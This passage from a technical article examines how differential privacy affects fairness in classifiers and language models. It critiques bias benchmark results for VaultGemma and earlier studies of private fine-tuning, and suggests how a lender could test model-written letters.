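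With logistic regression, both metrics worsened as privacy became stronger. With Group-DRO, Unequal Risk also worsened, even though the method is designed to prevent it, while the adjusted ratio varied widely and showed no significant relation to the privacy budget. Private PCA did not seem to harm fairness, but it was doubtful whether it protected privacy.

Noe and colleagues describe all three methods as DP-SGD, which is misleading because only Group-DRO adds noise to gradients. Their PCA adds noise to a summary of the features, and their logistic regression library adds it to the training objective, as Ganev and colleagues explain. The experiment is therefore better evidence about three private methods than about DP-SGD in three settings.

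### Choosing metrics for each method

Findings about DP-SGD do not carry over to models trained on noisy reports or synthetic records, or vice versa. The lender should measure the accuracy, demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity gaps separately for each method, using real test records with true group labels, and add checks specific to that method.

| Method | What the privacy budget protects | Additional checks |
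|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Whole training records | True and false positive rates by group, to detect a collapsed model |
| Randomized response on the group attribute | Group membership only | Direction of each gap; a baseline trained without the attribute |
| Private synthetic data | Whole records used to fit the generator | Group sizes and base rates in the synthetic data; results from several synthetic datasets |

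The direction of the gap matters because its absolute size can hide a reversal. On another artificial dataset from Makhlouf and Arcolezi, the demographic parity gap went from 39 points in favour of one group to 33 points in favour of the other. Because the absolute gap fell, the change would be within any tolerance.

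## Evaluating private language models

Suppose the lender also uses a language model to write letters to its applicants. A letter has no true label, so nobody can count true and false positives, but letters to women could still be colder than those to men. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every next token (a word or part of a word), and a stereotype can shift these probabilities without changing any yes-or-no decision. Most language tests also define groups by the people a text mentions, whereas the lender's groups are made up of the applicants its model evaluates.

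Demographic parity and equalized odds still apply when the model's output is a label. For other outputs, researchers need other measures. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, applied four kinds of test to the same private model:

- Sentence scoring compares the probabilities of a stereotypical sentence and a similar alternative.
- Text completion has the model continue prompts about different groups, and other software rates the tone.
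- Tabular classification describes a person's record in words and asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person earns more than $50,000.
- Question answering offers a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped one and "Can't be determined".

### One private model and two baselines

The private model is VaultGemma-1B, which has 1 billion parameters. Google pretrained it with DP-SGD at ε = 2, using batches of about 518,000 text sequences (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). Tenorio and colleagues knew of no other publicly available language model pretrained this way.

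VaultGemma's privacy budget applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person, so if someone's details appear in ten sequences, the bound for that person is closer to ε = 20. Google found no memorized text in about a million training samples. However, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested passages that occur at least five times in a public text collection in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, and VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the non-private Gemma-2-2B.

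Privacy also made the model much weaker. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, VaultGemma scored 11%, compared with 40% for the non-private Gemma-3-1B and 6% for GPT-2, a model from 2019.

Tenorio and colleagues compared VaultGemma with two non-private baselines on ten benchmarks. Gemma-3-1B is the same size as VaultGemma but belongs to a newer model family. Gemma-2-2B shares VaultGemma's training data but has twice as many parameters. Because of these differences, neither comparison isolates the effect of privacy. None of the three models has had instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests.

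### Scoring pairs of sentences

A sentence's score $\ell$ is the average log-probability of its tokens, each given the ones before it. For a sentence of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, it is

$$\ell=\frac{\log P(a)+\log P(b\mid a)+\log P(c\mid a,b)}{3}.$$

The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence has the higher $\ell$. A score of 50 is neutral, and a score of 100 means that the stereotypical sentence has the higher $\ell$ in every pair.

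| Benchmark | Items | VaultGemma-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, word in a sentence | 2,106 | 62.62 | 64.36 | 66.57 |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 2,123 | 51.95 | 54.05 | 57.56 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 58.04 | 62.96 | 64.34 |
| WinoBias Type 1 | 396 | 50.25 | 58.84 | 62.12 |
| WinoBias Type 2 | 396 | 61.62 | 61.36 | 61.87 |

The private model is closest to neutral on four of the five measures. Its 8.6-point difference from Gemma-3-1B on WinoBias Type 1 is probably real, since the 95% margin is about 7 points even if the two results are treated as independent. The StereoSet differences of about 2 points are within the 3-point margin. The averages also hide strong stereotypes. The private model scored 78 on the CrowS-Pairs items about sexual orientation. On the items about disability, it scored 64 and Gemma-3-1B scored 61.

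A model that picks sentences at random also gets the ideal score of 50. StereoSet includes an unrelated sentence in each item to detect this. VaultGemma ranked a meaningful sentence above the unrelated one in 97% of the items in the first version and 87% in the second, nearly as often as the baselines. WinoBias has no unrelated sentences, so this check can't be applied to VaultGemma's near-perfect score of 50.25.

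WinoBias measures whether a model links occupations to genders. In a Type 1 sentence such as "The doctor hired the nurse because he was busy", the reader has to use the meaning to work out who "he" is. In a Type 2 sentence such as "The nurse phoned the doctor and told him about a patient", grammar is enough. Tenorio and colleagues conclude that privacy weakens stereotypical associations but has little effect where grammar is enough. However, grammar shows only that "him" refers to the doctor, not whether the doctor is a man. The private model's score of 62 on Type 2 suggests that it still links occupations to genders about as strongly as the baselines do. It may just be worse at working out who the pronoun refers to in Type 1 sentences, which would also bring its Type 1 score close to 50.

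They also suggest that DP-SGD smooths the model's probabilities. Smoothing alone can't explain the result, because the stereotype score counts only which sentence the model scores as more likely. If privacy halved every difference in $\ell$, the stereotype score would stay the same.

### Rating what the model writes

For text completion, the models wrote up to 50 tokens after each prompt. One classifier rated regard, meaning how favourably the text portrays the group. Other tools rated sentiment and toxicity. For regard and sentiment, the bias gap averages the differences between two groups in the shares of positive, neutral and negative texts:

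$$\frac{|\Delta_{\text{pos}}|+|\Delta_{\text{neu}}|+|\Delta_{\text{neg}}|}{3}.$$

For toxicity, the gap is the difference in the share of toxic texts. The table gives some of the gaps in points. BOLD takes its prompts from Wikipedia, and HolisticBias builds its prompts from templates.

| Measure | Prompts | Groups | VaultGemma-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regard | BOLD | Men, women | 0.75 | 5.36 | 3.98 |
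| Regard | HolisticBias | Men, women | 2.35 | 0.90 | 1.96 |
| Sentiment | BOLD | Men, women | 2.60 | 6.46 | 2.25 |
| Sentiment | HolisticBias | Men, women | 2.15 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Toxicity | HolisticBias | White, Black | 0.79 | 2.10 | 2.05 |

On HolisticBias, the private model's gender gap in sentiment is about five times as large as the baselines', the opposite of the WinoBias result. But this gap could easily be due to chance. If the 6,020 prompts divide evenly between men, women, white people and Black people, each group has about 1,500 texts. Two groups with identical true shares would then show an average gap of roughly 1.3 points, because the gap is an absolute difference and chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. The private model's 2.15 is not far above that, and the baselines' 0.40 and 0.42 are unusually low.

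Two sets of prompts, two pairs of groups and three measures give 12 comparisons. The private model has the smallest gap in four of them, the number expected if all three models were equally biased.

The largest difference, in regard on BOLD, is harder to attribute to chance, but the size of the gap doesn't show which group it favors. Gemma-3-1B portrayed women positively 8 points more often than men. This advantage disappeared in the private model, which is an improvement only if the aim is equal treatment rather than better treatment of a disadvantaged group.

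### Tests the models could not do

The tabular tests used Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, with zero, four or eight solved examples in the prompt. Each test set had equal numbers of every combination of group and outcome, so every group had a base rate of 50% and the fairness metrics did not have to conflict.

Accuracy was mostly close to 50%, so small gaps are weak evidence of fairness. On Adult with four examples balanced by race and income, Gemma-3-1B had an accuracy of 66% and an equalized odds gap of 12 points. The private model had a gap of 5 points, but its accuracy was 54%.

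On German Credit with eight examples, the private model's accuracy and all its fairness gaps are 0.00. An evaluator who looked only at the fairness gaps would see a perfect result. The model can't have given everyone the same answer, because that would be right half the time on balanced data. More likely, it produced no usable answers and the software recorded the missing values as zeros. The prompts may have exceeded the model's input limit, which Google's *vaultgemma 1b* model card gives as 1,024 tokens.

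An inaccurate model can still have large gaps between groups. Given no examples on COMPAS, Gemma-3-1B was right 44% of the time and had a demographic parity gap of 50 points between white and Black defendants. Tenorio and colleagues write that the models gave every defendant in this dataset the same prediction, but that can't be true here, because identical predictions would leave no demographic parity gap.

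Question answering had a similar problem. BBQ, the question-answering benchmark, includes ambiguous questions, for which "Can't be determined" is correct, and questions whose context gives the answer. On the second kind, the private model was right 31% to 36% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three options. Its stereotype scores of 49 to 51 on the ambiguous questions are therefore uninformative. Gemma-2-2B was right 45% to 50% of the time, clearly better than guessing, so its scores of 46 to 52 are slightly more informative. But the stereotype score excludes every "Can't be determined" answer. A model that correctly gives this answer 98 times out of 100 and chooses the stereotype twice would score 100, the worst possible result.

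### Earlier studies of private fine-tuning

Many organizations will take a public model and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on their own data. Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024), in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a model with 82 million parameters, in this way on text from Wikipedia. They used six measures of gender bias, including differences in toxicity, sentiment and the occupations mentioned. All six were higher after private than after non-private fine-tuning.

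The table shows their results for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for StereoSet items on race and religion.

| Model | Toxicity gap, women minus men | Stereotype wins |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.018 | 60.2% |
| Non-private fine-tuning | 0.016 | 57.3% |
| ε = 3 | 0.052 | 60.1% |
| ε = 10 | 0.079 | 58.4% |
| ε = 20 | 0.087 | 58.2% |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that differential privacy amplifies bias, and their private models do have much larger toxicity gaps than the original model. However, private fine-tuning did not add stereotypes about race and religion. Non-private fine-tuning reduced these stereotypes, while private fine-tuning at ε = 3 produced almost none of that reduction. As privacy weakened, the toxicity gap grew but the stereotype result improved.

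The private models used the same learning rate and batches of 16 examples as the non-private one. These settings are probably poor for DP-SGD because small batches leave more noise in each update. Tuning them might have reduced the harm.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that private training adds bias because sentences that contradict a stereotype are rarer in the training data and produce larger gradients, which clipping shortens more. They added a copy of the training text in which they swapped 124 male words with 124 female words, so that "she" appears with "doctor" as often as "he" does. This reduced the added bias. But each original sentence then influences two training records, so the privacy accounting must cover both.

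This explanation conflicts with the one Tenorio and colleagues give for their sentence scores, that DP-SGD limits the learning of frequent pairings between groups and stereotypes. Differential privacy limits the influence of single records, so it should affect frequent patterns least. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented facts in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. Without privacy, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 even that was not enough. This favours Srivastava and colleagues' account of what a private model fails to learn, although neither they nor Tenorio and colleagues tested their explanation by varying how often a stereotype occurs in pretraining.

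In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT, a text classification model, to detect toxic comments, a task with true labels. They used two datasets, Jigsaw and UC Berkeley, and privacy budgets from 0.5 to 9. They compared comments mentioning each of six groups (men, women, transgender, white, Black and Asian people) with all other comments.

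| Measure | Jigsaw: non-private | Jigsaw: ε = 0.5 | UC Berkeley: non-private | UC Berkeley: ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 81% | 64% | 62% | 37% |
| Comments labelled toxic | 14% | 15% | 23% | 16% |
| AUC | 94.6% | 87.2% | 85.5% | 79.0% |

Equalized odds mostly improved under strict privacy because the model missed more toxic comments in every group, which brought the groups' true positive rates closer together. Islam and colleagues recognize that this reflects a less capable model rather than a less biased one. They write that equalized odds always improves, but it was best without privacy for comments about Black people in the UC Berkeley data.

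Demographic parity worsened by 2 to 3 points on Jigsaw and improved by 4 to 11 on UC Berkeley. Islam and colleagues attribute this to the models labelling more comments toxic on Jigsaw and fewer on UC Berkeley.

Islam and colleagues gave most weight to three measures based on AUC. One is the AUC within each group, and the other two compare toxic comments about a group with non-toxic comments about other people, and the reverse. All three fell for every group at ε = 0.5, which they count as increased bias. But a fall in a group's AUC shows only that the model got worse for that group. It shows unequal harm if the fall is larger than for other groups. Overall AUC also fell, by 7.4 points on Jigsaw and 6.5 on UC Berkeley, and on each dataset the AUC within the group fell by more than that for only three of the six groups. On Jigsaw, it fell by 9.7 points for comments about men and by 0.8 for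 comments about transgender people.

### Newer tests and better baselines

Research on private language models since May 2026 has focused more on factual errors and leakage than on social bias, but it suggests ways to improve fairness tests. Ramesh and colleagues compared VaultGemma with four non-private models, including GPT-2 XL, which performs about as well as VaultGemma on standard benchmarks. When the models wrote articles on scientific topics, the source article supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, 39.1% of GPT-2 XL's and 50.3% of Gemma-2-2B's. Adding GPT-2 XL to the WinoBias test would help show whether the private model's neutral score comes from private training or from limited capability. GPT-2 XL was trained on older data, so it should supplement the Gemma baselines rather than replace them.

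Fine-tuning could get VaultGemma well above chance on some labeled tasks, but not all. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma sorted news by topic with 83% to 84% accuracy after private fine-tuning at ε = 3 to 8. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, its accuracy was only 36% to 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. A fairness gap measured on MNLI would be as uninformative as those on German Credit.

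Differential privacy can protect some records less than others. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) reports membership inference attacks on synthetic text from three differentially private generators. Differential privacy reduced the attacks' average success at every privacy budget, but high-risk records remained easier to identify than randomly chosen ones. The comparison was based on risk rather than demographics, so the result does not show that any demographic group is less protected.

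The lender could test its letters by giving the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or gender. It should generate several letters for each application with the private model, the same model fine-tuned without privacy, and the model before fine-tuning. Human readers could rate the tone of each letter without knowing which model wrote it. They should also check whether each letter states the decision correctly, because a model whose letters are equally useless for all applicants would show no gap in tone.
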